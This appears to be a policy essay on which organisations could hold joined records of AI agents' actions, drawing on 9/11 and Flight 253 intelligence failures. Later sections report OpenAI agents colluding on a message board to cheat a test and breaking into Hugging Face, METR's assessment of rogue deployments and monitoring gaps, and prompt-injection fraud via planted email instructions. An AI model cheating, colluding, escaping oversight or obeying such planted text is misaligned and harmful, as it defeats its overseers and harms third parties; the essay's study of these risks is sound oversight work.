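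Congress created the centre in 2004 and made it the government's primary organisation for analysing and integrating intelligence on terrorism. Five years later, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, boarded a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit with explosives hidden on him. The device caught fire but did not explode, and it injured him and two other passengers.

A White House review (2010) found that the government had enough information to potentially disrupt the plot. On 18 November, Abdulmutallab's father had told US embassy officers in Nigeria that his son might be under the influence of extremists and planned to go to Yemen. Other reports described the plans of al Qaeda's branch in Yemen, and some contained fragments about a person officials later believed to be Abdulmutallab. Analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could see all of this before the attack.

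The embassy recommended putting Abdulmutallab on the No Fly list. Officials at the CIA and the NCTC decided that they had enough information to enter him in a general database of suspected terrorists, but not enough to put him on a watchlist. The missing information was in other reports, but the NCTC's watchlisting office didn't look for it because its standard practice was to process what it received. No one would have searched those reports unless the information already in hand had made him look more dangerous.

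Simple mistakes made this worse. Someone misspelled Abdulmutallab's name, so the State Department at first believed he had no valid US visa. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) notes that a search allowing for variant spellings, or one using his passport number, would probably have found the visa. A CIA office searched for his name in a database that contained the key reports, but its search was too narrow to find them.

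### Access and recognition

Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that the 2009 failure differed from the 2001 failure because the agencies had shared the intelligence but failed to "connect, integrate, and understand" it. Two members of the Senate committee, Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, disagreed and saw some of the same failures as in 2001.

The committee's list of 14 points of failure partly supports both sides. Twelve of the points concern why nobody connected the reports, and three of those are mainly about access. The CIA did not distribute some reports to all the right offices, it held back an important one until after the attack, and an FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her computer profile was misconfigured. A fourth combines a failure to connect reports with a failure to distribute them. Most of the others involve people who had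 access, or could have had it, but did not search, recognise a connection or follow it up.

The two cases show that wide access is not enough, though they do not separate access from recognition as neatly as Blair suggested. A common body that held every log from the 41 companies in the purchasing fraud could still fail as the NCTC did, if nobody compared the changes of bank details in those logs.

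Both inquiries began with failures, so they can't show how often fusion works. The White House says analysts helped prevent attacks on numerous other occasions, many of which the public will never hear about. If so, the NCTC may have been much better than nothing, but outsiders can't measure how much better.

### Whose job it was

When the Senate committee asked who was responsible for connecting the reports, the NCTC replied that "no one entity" had sole responsibility. It regarded the work as a team effort. The CIA also had a duty to analyse terrorist threats, and the government had deliberately made the two agencies' work overlap so that one could catch what the other missed.

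This kind of backup works best when the two teams make different mistakes. If each independently missed half of all threats, together they would miss only a quarter. But in December 2009, analysts at both agencies were focused on possible attacks against Americans in Yemen, so both were likely to overlook a plot against a plane bound for Detroit. A developer and a deployer who both checked an agent's work would have the same weakness if they used the same monitoring software and looked for the same kinds of fraud.

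Chambliss and Burr wanted one agency to have ultimate responsibility, with the others as a check. The White House review rejected a reorganisation, but agreed that no part of government had taken charge of the threat and followed it through. According to Voice of America (2010), President Obama told the agencies to assign "clear lines of responsibility" for pursuing leads immediately.

The senators were right about at least one gap. The NCTC's daily threat reports covered only the most serious threats, and no single office examined the rest, which included Abdulmutallab. A common body that ranked cases by the loss to each company would likewise overlook the directory fraud, in which 600 companies each lost $480. A duty to connect records has to include cases that look minor, because a chain of ordinary steps usually looks minor.

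### The state and local fusion centres

The United States also tried fusion on a smaller scale. After the 2001 attacks, states and cities used federal grants to set up fusion centres, which were meant to pass national intelligence to local police and analyse suspicious activity they noticed. In October 2012, a Senate subcommittee reported on its two-year investigation of the centres.

The subcommittee examined 610 draft intelligence reports that federal officers at the centres had filed from April 2009 to April 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, nearly a third, because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect privacy and civil liberties. According to the summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012), the subcommittee's overall finding was that the centres threatened civil liberties and had done little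 to combat terrorism.

The department had credited the centres with helping to uncover plots, including one in 2009 to bomb the New York subway. The investigators checked its success stories and found that they "did not always fit the facts" (The Washington Times, 2012). The investigators found no case in which a centre had made a "clear and unique" contribution to catching a terrorist or stopping a plot.

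Homeland Security called the report out of date and misleading, and objected that it relied on limited data from two to three years earlier. In Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012), one defender argued that judging the centres on counterterrorism alone was unrealistic. He compared them to an interstate highway that the government built to run from Maine to Florida, knowing that local drivers would use it for short trips. He also said that over the previous year the centres had helped produce about 25,000 vetted reports of suspicious activity and train some 250,000 officers.

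Other politicians were divided. The subcommittee's parent committee credited the centres with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases. Dansky (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, disputed that claim. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman King Statement on Fusion Center Report from Senate Subcommittee* supports the view that the criticism was too sweeping. Susan Collins, the parent committee's senior Republican, called the report an important contribution. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senator Collins’ Statement on Fusion Centers Report* says the department was already acting on several recommendations but needed better measures of the centres' performance.

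The subcommittee's test was strict, because a centre that supplied a useful piece of a case would still fail if the FBI would have solved the case anyway. The centres may also have helped local police in ways that never appeared in reports to Washington. But the test is the right one for deciding whether joining records adds anything. The count of 25,000 reports cannot settle that, because it measures how much the centres produced, not whether anyone used it. A common body for agents' records could make the same mistake by publishing only the number of suspicious chains it had flagged.

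### Whether the pieces were obvious at the time

Analysts had to find the six reports that mattered among thousands of others, many about threats that seemed more urgent, and without the hindsight that now makes those six stand out. The 9/11 Commission quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, who wrote that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House in 2001, testified to tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. With that many warnings, one more about a suicide hijacking would have been hard to notice.

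This is a serious objection to any inquiry that works backwards from a disaster, but it is weaker for 2001 because several people recognised the significance of the information before the attacks. The FBI analyst who found the cable about Hazmi understood it immediately. A supervisor in Minneapolis, arguing with headquarters about Moussaoui, said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. The Cole agent excluded from the search for Mihdhar wrote that "someday someone will die". However, agents must have written many equally worried messages about suspects who turned out to be harmless, and no commission has published those.

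A better answer is to decide in advance what would count as a warning. The Commission describes a method that intelligence agencies had developed after Pearl Harbor:

1. Imagine how an enemy might carry out a surprise attack.
2. Identify the signs that would give away the most dangerous versions.
3. Collect information on those signs.
4. Prepare defences, or at least a way to get an earlier warning.

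The CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not applied this method to aircraft used as weapons. The Commission believes that if the Center had done so, it would soon have realised that the attackers' main difficulty was finding a suicide operative who could fly a large jet. Flight training would then have been one of the signs to look for. Anyone already looking for that sign could have recognised the importance of the Phoenix memo and Moussaoui's flight lessons before the attacks.

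For the purchasing fraud, the holder might ask whether one new bank account has appeared in several unrelated companies' supplier files within a week. Someone could write that question today without knowing which supplier's mailbox a fraudster will break into. But a holder with a good list of questions could still miss a kind of attack that nobody had imagined.

### The cost of letting more people look

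The 9/11 Commission partly blamed the 2001 failure on the rule that people must show a "need to know" before seeing a secret, since nobody can tell in advance who will need a particular report. It wanted agencies to keep their own databases but let approved users elsewhere in government search them. Reports would leave out how an agency obtained the information, and the system would record who made each query.

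Wide access to records has led to large leaks. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. She could copy the cables because the department shared them over a military network with a very large number of users. After the leak, the department cut the network off from its cable database, so people with a legitimate use for the cables also lost access. In 2023, Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old in the Air National Guard whose job was to maintain computer systems, was arrested for posting secret documents in an online chat group.

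A log of queries can help identify who took documents, but only after they are gone. It works better as a deterrent, and better still when someone checks it for unusual behaviour, such as an analyst in Iraq downloading cables from every embassy in the world. Agents' records would need at least as much protection, since they can contain working passwords as well as secrets.

Experts still disagreed about the balance after the 2009 attempt. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended wider access to certain counterterrorism information. A separate review panel, led by a former deputy director of the CIA, opposed one of the committee's recommendations for widening access, but the committee kept it. Automatic searches might reduce this conflict for agents' records. A computer could compare supplier files from all 41 companies, and an analyst would need to open only the entries that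 matched.

### What a holder would need in order to act

Suppose a common body runs that search every hour and finds the fraudster's account in three companies' supplier files. A named member of staff has to be responsible for following up the result until the case is closed, even if the account turns out to belong to a genuine supplier. Otherwise the developer may assume that the body is dealing with it, while the body assumes that the companies are.

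The holder also needs enough people to check the records. Dale Watson, the FBI's head of counterterrorism in 2001, told the Commission he wished he had had 500 analysts looking at threats from Bin Ladin "instead of two". Several analysts in the 2009 case said their daily workload left too little time to search the many separate databases. If the hourly searches produced 60 matches a day and each took 20 minutes to check, the work would take 20 hours a day, so the common body would need at least three full-time analysts, before allowing for holidays or difficult cases.

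Deadlines also matter. The FBI labeled its search for Mihdhar "routine," which gave the New York agent 30 days to look for him, but the attacks were only two weeks away. If a common body allowed 30 days for a routine inquiry about an AI agent, the developer's logs could expire before the body asked for them. It would need to tell the developer to preserve the logs as soon as the match appeared, even if nobody could examine them until the following week.

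Finally, the holder needs the power to intervene, or a quick way to reach someone who does. The State Department could have cancelled Abdulmutallab's visa on its own authority, but it relied on the intelligence agencies to decide whether he belonged on a watchlist. They decided that he did not, and nobody cancelled the visa.

The arrest of Moussaoui is a better model. The Minneapolis agents could not prove he was a terrorist, and they did not get permission to search his laptop before the attacks. But he had overstayed his visa, so immigration officers could detain him at once, which ended his flight training. A holder of agents' records could similarly take a small, reversible measure while the evidence was still weak. For example, it might ask the bank to hold a payment for 24 hours and leave any decision about fault until later. If the account was genuine, the supplier would be paid a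 day late.

More authority also makes mistakes more harmful. The 9/11 Commission acknowledged that its proposed centre's most serious disadvantage was that it might concentrate too much power in one place, and said that a law or executive order must define the limits of the centre's authority over other agencies. A body that could freeze any AI agent's payments on suspicion could put a small company out of business with several mistaken freezes in a row. Companies would need a fast way to challenge a freeze, and the body would need an incentive to lift it promptly.

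### Whether AI reviewers remove the limit on attention

In 2009, analysts had to remember one report while reading another. 5,000 reports form about 12.5 million pairs, and at a minute per pair, one person would need more than 100 years of full-time work to check them all. An AI reviewer could compare far more pairs, overnight if necessary, and would have little trouble with a misspelled name. It could also do the extra research on minor cases that the NCTC's watchlisting office did not do.

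Automated review can already start an investigation. In May 2026, one blocked request about virus research led Anthropic to the platform serving life scientists. Finding out what was behind the request took further work, and the operator returned within days of the ban, so better detection did not solve the problem of authority.

Interpreting a chain is harder than flagging one request. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* notes that current tools usually miss the decisive step even when they have the full trace. Nobody seems to have published a test of AI reviewers on records pooled from several organisations, where the formats would differ and some links would be missing. A reviewer that wrongly connected one in every 1,000 pairs of reports would also produce about 12,500 false leads from those 5,000 reports. The shortage of attention would then be in checking leads rather than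 reading reports.

Text planted in the records can also mislead AI reviewers more easily than human analysts. To investigate the purchasing fraud, a reviewer would have to read the fraudster's email, including the small print addressed to AI systems. The fraudster could add a line there saying that the accounts department had already confirmed the new bank details. So the reviewer should not be able to close a case or release a payment by itself, and it should check claims in the logs using something the fraudster cannot change, such as the supplier's phone number already on file.

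## Who could hold the joined record for frontier AI deployments

The holder has to obtain the records, link them, keep them lawfully, and act before the money or data is gone. It also needs a reason to look for the truth even when it is embarrassing. Besides the developer, the deployer, industry bodies and government, the holder could be a cloud host, the operator of a marketplace or payment network, or an outside evaluator. A cloud host already runs models for many companies, and a marketplace or payment network operator can see how those companies' agents affect one another. An outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a developer allows to examine its models and safety practices, can sometimes read records that the developer shows nobody else.

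| Candidate | What it can obtain | Can it link the records? | May it lawfully hold them? | Can it intervene in time? | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models' prompts and outputs, with gaps for zero retention and cloud hosts | Across its own customers | Usually, within contracts and privacy law | Yes, by blocking a request or account | Wants to catch misuse, but its model may be at fault |
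| Deployer | Its agents' work, permissions and purpose | Yes, inside the company | Usually, with limits on staff and customer data | Yes, down to a single payment | Bears many of the losses, but may be careless or dishonest |
| Cloud host | Some prompts and outputs, and customers' use of its computers | By customer account, rarely by task | As far as its contracts allow | Yes, but often only by cutting a customer off | Sells to the customer in question |
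| Platform or payment network | Every transaction on its own system | Yes, on its own system | Usually, for running that system | Yes, by holding a transaction | Needs users' trust, but earns fees on volume |
| Industry body | What its members send | Only if members share identifiers | Warnings, yes; detailed logs are risky under competition law | Only through its members | Answers to its members |
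| Government authority | What the law lets it demand | Yes, if it can require shared identifiers | Only with legal authority | Seldom within seconds | Protects the public, but may want the data for other purposes |
| Outside evaluator | What the company agrees to show | Inside that company | Under a contract | No | Has no product to defend, but needs the company's cooperation |

The cloud host is a weak candidate to hold the joined record. It serves thousands of customers and several developers' models, so it could in principle find the fraudster's planted instruction in many companies' prompts. But AWS keeps prompts for only some of the models it rents out, and it ties what it keeps to a customer's account, so it would not know that one request came from the accounts manager's job and the next from the purchasing manager's. Suspending the manufacturer's account would also stop every legitimate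 invoice.

A marketplace is much better placed to deal with the sellers' pricing agents. It has every price change in order, so it can see prices rise together without reading anyone's prompts. It can also make shared identifiers a condition of selling there. But it can earn more when prices rise. On a 10% commission, it earns $4 from a $40 sale and $5 from a $50 one, so the increase reduces its income only if sales fall by more than a fifth. The marketplace therefore has little reason to volunteer the data, and a competition authority would need to be able to ask for it.

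Whether a holder may lawfully keep records depends heavily on why it wants them. EU data protection law lets a company keep personal data only for a stated purpose, and only for as long as that purpose requires. A bank can easily justify keeping a record of each payment, but a general store of agents' logs, kept in case they prove useful later, would be much harder to justify. The five Dutch banks closed a working joint monitoring system when the law changed.

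Reid and colleagues find that as agents deal with more outsiders, the controls shift from ones the deploying organisation can apply itself to shared rules and public infrastructure. For some of the risks they examine, no existing organisation is in a position to act.

### Which laws require logs or incident reports

The law could fill some of these gaps by requiring companies to keep records or report what went wrong. The main AI rules require a little of both.

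| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Reports of serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| EU AI Act, on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Suppliers and deployers | Automatic logs; suppliers also report serious incidents | Logs kept for at least six months; reports within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases |
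| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Reports of critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | Providers of AI services | Reports of unlawful content and of users' misuse | No fixed number of days |

The EU AI Act's duties for developers of the most capable models have applied since August 2025, and its timetable allowed the European Commission to start fining them a year later. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers usually use it to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute, a developer that signs the code must update the authorities on an incident every four weeks until it is resolved, send a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the documents for at least five years. It must also give users, outside parties and companies that build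 on its models a way to report incidents to it. In late 2025 the institute found no public information on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta would report serious incidents.

The duty to keep logs of high-risk uses comes closest to requiring part of a joined record, but it may not bind most companies yet. It was due to start in August 2026, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Once in force, it would cover the four agents that handled the mortgage application if the lender were in the EU, but not a purchasing agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

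SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets a high threshold for reports. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. It is debatable whether the July intrusion at Hugging Face would qualify, since nobody was hurt and the models were taking a test. The largest developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries describe risks in general, so the office would not receive logs of what the agents did.

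The federal government has relied on pledges so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A bill called the FRONTIER Act would require independent verification. Singh's *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026) says OpenAI supports that provision. No current federal rule seems to require developers to log their agents' actions or report incidents involving the agents.

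None of these laws requires records that investigators could link across companies. Even a report under the code of practice covers only the events the developer knows about. No law requires the manufacturer, its accounts provider and its bank to use a common identifier. The purchasing fraud would probably fall outside all four sets of rules in the table, because it is too small, involves no high-risk use, and injures nobody. The manufacturer might report it to the police or its insurer as an ordinary theft, without mentioning an AI agent.

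### A developer's most capable models, used inside the company

When a developer's staff use its newest models for their own research, the developer is also the deployer and governs every agent involved. It can read the models' full reasoning, set all the permissions, and keep logs for as long as it likes, so a joined record should be easier to build here than anywhere else. Outsiders, however, have the least chance here of finding out whether the developer has built one, and the agents may be more capable than any on sale.

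METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, studied such agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and told it how they monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly resistant to the companies' security measures. It expected the agents to be able to make such deployments substantially more resistant within months.

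The July intrusion at Hugging Face tested how well OpenAI was monitoring its own agents. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 of these agents, each in a supposedly isolated environment, used a shared message board to help one another cheat on a test. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had the test answers.

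OpenAI had some of the evidence weeks earlier, in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. It didn't need anyone else's permission to combine them. As in the 2009 airliner case, people inside the organisation had important pieces of the evidence, but nobody acted on them.

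OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, the company already had a monitor that could have caught the intrusion but was not using it in its tests of an unreleased and highly capable model.

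Gaps in coverage remained after the incident. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimate that 75% to 94% of the traffic from capable agents on one internal interface was eligible for monitoring, compared with 99.2% for OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. On 18 November, OpenAI said that it now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That would be a large improvement, but it would not show how quickly someone looks at an alert, whether that person can stop the agents, or how well other developers monitor their own agents.

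Even a perfect internal record would have covered only OpenAI's side of the attack. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI also found that the agents had used exposed login details belonging to other organisations. These organisations may have had an odd login in their records and no way to tell where it came from.

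OpenAI now publishes what it learns about its models' effects on third parties on a page called *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, but the page only covers problems that OpenAI has found. It would help victims more if they could send every large developer the time and network address of a suspicious login and have each one search its agents' logs for a match. A developer could answer yes or no without revealing its research. But a no from a company with something to hide would be hard to trust unless someone independent could check the search.

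### Outside evaluators with access to internal records

The best precedent for that kind of independent check is the investigation that followed the July intrusion. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They examined the agents' actions and reasoning, which is much closer to reading a joined record than most evaluations are. They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

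The agents had put more than 70,000 messages and files on their board. To read them all in six eight-hour days, three people would each have had to get through about eight a minute. The investigators must have relied on searches, samples or AI tools, so they could have missed something they didn't think to search for. Jackson and Ford describe the limits of the investigation as "terrifying". Although that is a strong word for an inquiry that established so much so quickly, three people working for a week is a small effort for the most serious known incident of its kind.

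METR had far longer at Anthropic, where staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen staff interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

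Readers can do little to narrow that range themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions freely, and had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

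METR's access still revealed something the public could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read, gave a central estimate of just under two and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

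METR's access sets a precedent for reviewing agents' records. A developer let outsiders read private documents, compare them with its public statements, and publish a conclusion that the developer might not have chosen. But METR was studying the pace of research, using totals and averages, and did not have to follow one agent's work from system to system. The study is therefore no evidence that an evaluator could link records or find a harmful chain of actions among millions of ordinary ones. An eleven-week study is also too slow to stop a payment, or an intrusion that lasts a few days.

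Anthropic would probably withhold most of the raw logs from agents that do research, because they contain details it doesn't want competitors to see. But an evaluator could report, for example, that an agent had got around a control and that staff had taken nine days to notice, without describing the research. The public might therefore learn more from a study of agents' behaviour than it did from the study of research speed.

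Anthropic announced wider access on 15 October, while METR was still working on that study. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have desks and equipment at the company, and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which facts fall within them. An independent adjudicator, like the one Chan and colleagues suggested for access to users' records, could make that decision with less of a conflict of interest.

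Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. But an examiner's agency can demand documents and order a bank to change what it does, while METR is there by invitation. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators, including how to fund them and protect their independence.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to go further. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside frontier developers, require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge fits the power to block training, which large companies might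 welcome if it kept newcomers out, better than it fits the evaluators. Letting evaluators read a company's records mainly exposes that company, and a rule limited to the largest developers would put little burden on small ones.

A more practical criticism is that evaluators depend on the companies they evaluate. In METR's study of the four developers, each company could withdraw without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR says its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on a company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the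 operational one, because it can't do this work unless companies give it access. A legal right of access would largely remove the problem.

An organization with access may also lack the expertise to use it. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said in October that evaluators need expertise in the particular system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She warned that someone who tests only the model can miss the effect of its harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. The harness matters even more for a joined record, because it determines which of the agent's actions are logged.

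Singh, who studies AI oversight, argues that saying agents "went rogue" in the Hugging Face intrusion obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that let them do it. An evaluator with a flawless log of all 1,200 agents could still overlook that responsibility. The record would also need to show who designed the test, who agreed to switch off the safeguards, and who heard about the message board in May.

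Only the developer can feasibly hold the full record for its internal agents, and an outside evaluator is the most feasible check on the developer. The evaluator would need a standing right to read the logs, a say in what the developer keeps, and someone other than the developer to settle disputes over redactions. Even then, the evaluator could not intervene in time, so the developer's own staff would have to be able to shut the agents down.

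### An agent inside one business

The manufacturer is an easier case because it knows what each job was for and controls its agents' logins and tool calls. It can also hold a payment within seconds, which neither an evaluator nor a regulator could do.

Storing the labelled events would take up very little space. Suppose the company handles 1,000 invoices a day and each produces six events. At the 588 bytes per event that Mishra and Sharad measured, the events would take up about 3.5 megabytes a day, or less than a gigabyte in a year of 250 working days. Prompts and responses would take up far more space and reveal far more, so the manufacturer might keep them for 90 days and the short events for several years. If the supplier complained after 45 days, investigators would still have both.

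Many small companies have nobody to run such a system. Their accounts provider or cloud host could run it for them, with the manufacturer deciding who may search it. This would avoid most of the legal difficulty, because the provider would keep the data on the manufacturer's instructions and not for its own purposes.

The manufacturer could still delete an entry that made it look careless. One inexpensive protection is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Each evening the manufacturer would send its auditor a hash of that day's log. The auditor could not read any invoices from the hash, but if the manufacturer later changed or deleted even one entry, the log would no longer match it. The hash would not reveal events that the manufacturer never logged, though the developer's own copy of the requests could, for as long as the developer kept it.

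None of this works against a dishonest deployer like the dating-app studio. The developer is the better holder there, because it can close the account without the studio's help. A deployer is a poor holder unless its agent's mistakes are likely to harm the deployer itself.

### The purchasing fraud across 41 companies

No candidate in the table could hold a complete record of the fraudster's campaign against 41 companies. The emails went to 41 mailboxes, the agents ran on five developers' models, and the companies used different banks and accounts systems. A central store covering all of them would need the agreement of well over 50 organisations, or a law that compelled them to take part. The fraud it would help catch was worth at most about $1.56 million, assuming every company paid $38,000.

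Stopping it requires much less. If all the money goes to one account, the receiving bank has a record of every payment. After the third large transfer from an unrelated company to an account opened last week, it could hold the money for 24 hours and ask the paying banks to check with their customers. The manufacturer would look at its own record, find that the new account number came from an email, and phone the supplier. The loss would be at most $114,000, even if the bank never recovered the first three payments. The bank would not need any agent's logs or need to know that AI was involved.

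The developers could warn each other about the planted instruction, through the Frontier Model Forum if its members agreed to cover ordinary fraud, and alert the companies whose agents had read it. This would help most if the fraudster had used 41 different bank accounts, because the payments would then have nothing obvious in common. A fraudster who also reworded the instruction for each company would be harder to find, and calling each supplier might be the only thing that worked.

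Finding out who was behind it would require an authority with legal powers, such as the police, to act before the developers' 30 days ran out. US law already lets investigators require providers of communications and computing services to preserve records for 90 days while the investigators seek a court order, and this probably covers companies that serve AI models. But investigators would have to know which developers to ask, and that may be written down only in the manufacturer's record.

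So someone could feasibly do each part of the job, as long as the parties can reach one another quickly. The bank needs a contact at the manufacturer who will answer within the 24 hours, and the manufacturer needs to have kept the records that contact will need.

The arrangement works only if there is a payment. Suppose the planted instruction had told each agent to email the company's confidential price list to a "new supplier". No money would move, so no bank would see the theft. The fraudster's email provider would receive 41 price lists in one mailbox, but it has no duty to look for them, and reading attachments would alarm many honest customers. The developers might find the instruction if they searched for it, but probably only after the lists had been sent. No candidate can yet both see the pattern in thefts like this and stop them, so a manufacturer would do better to prevent its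 purchasing agent from opening the price list.
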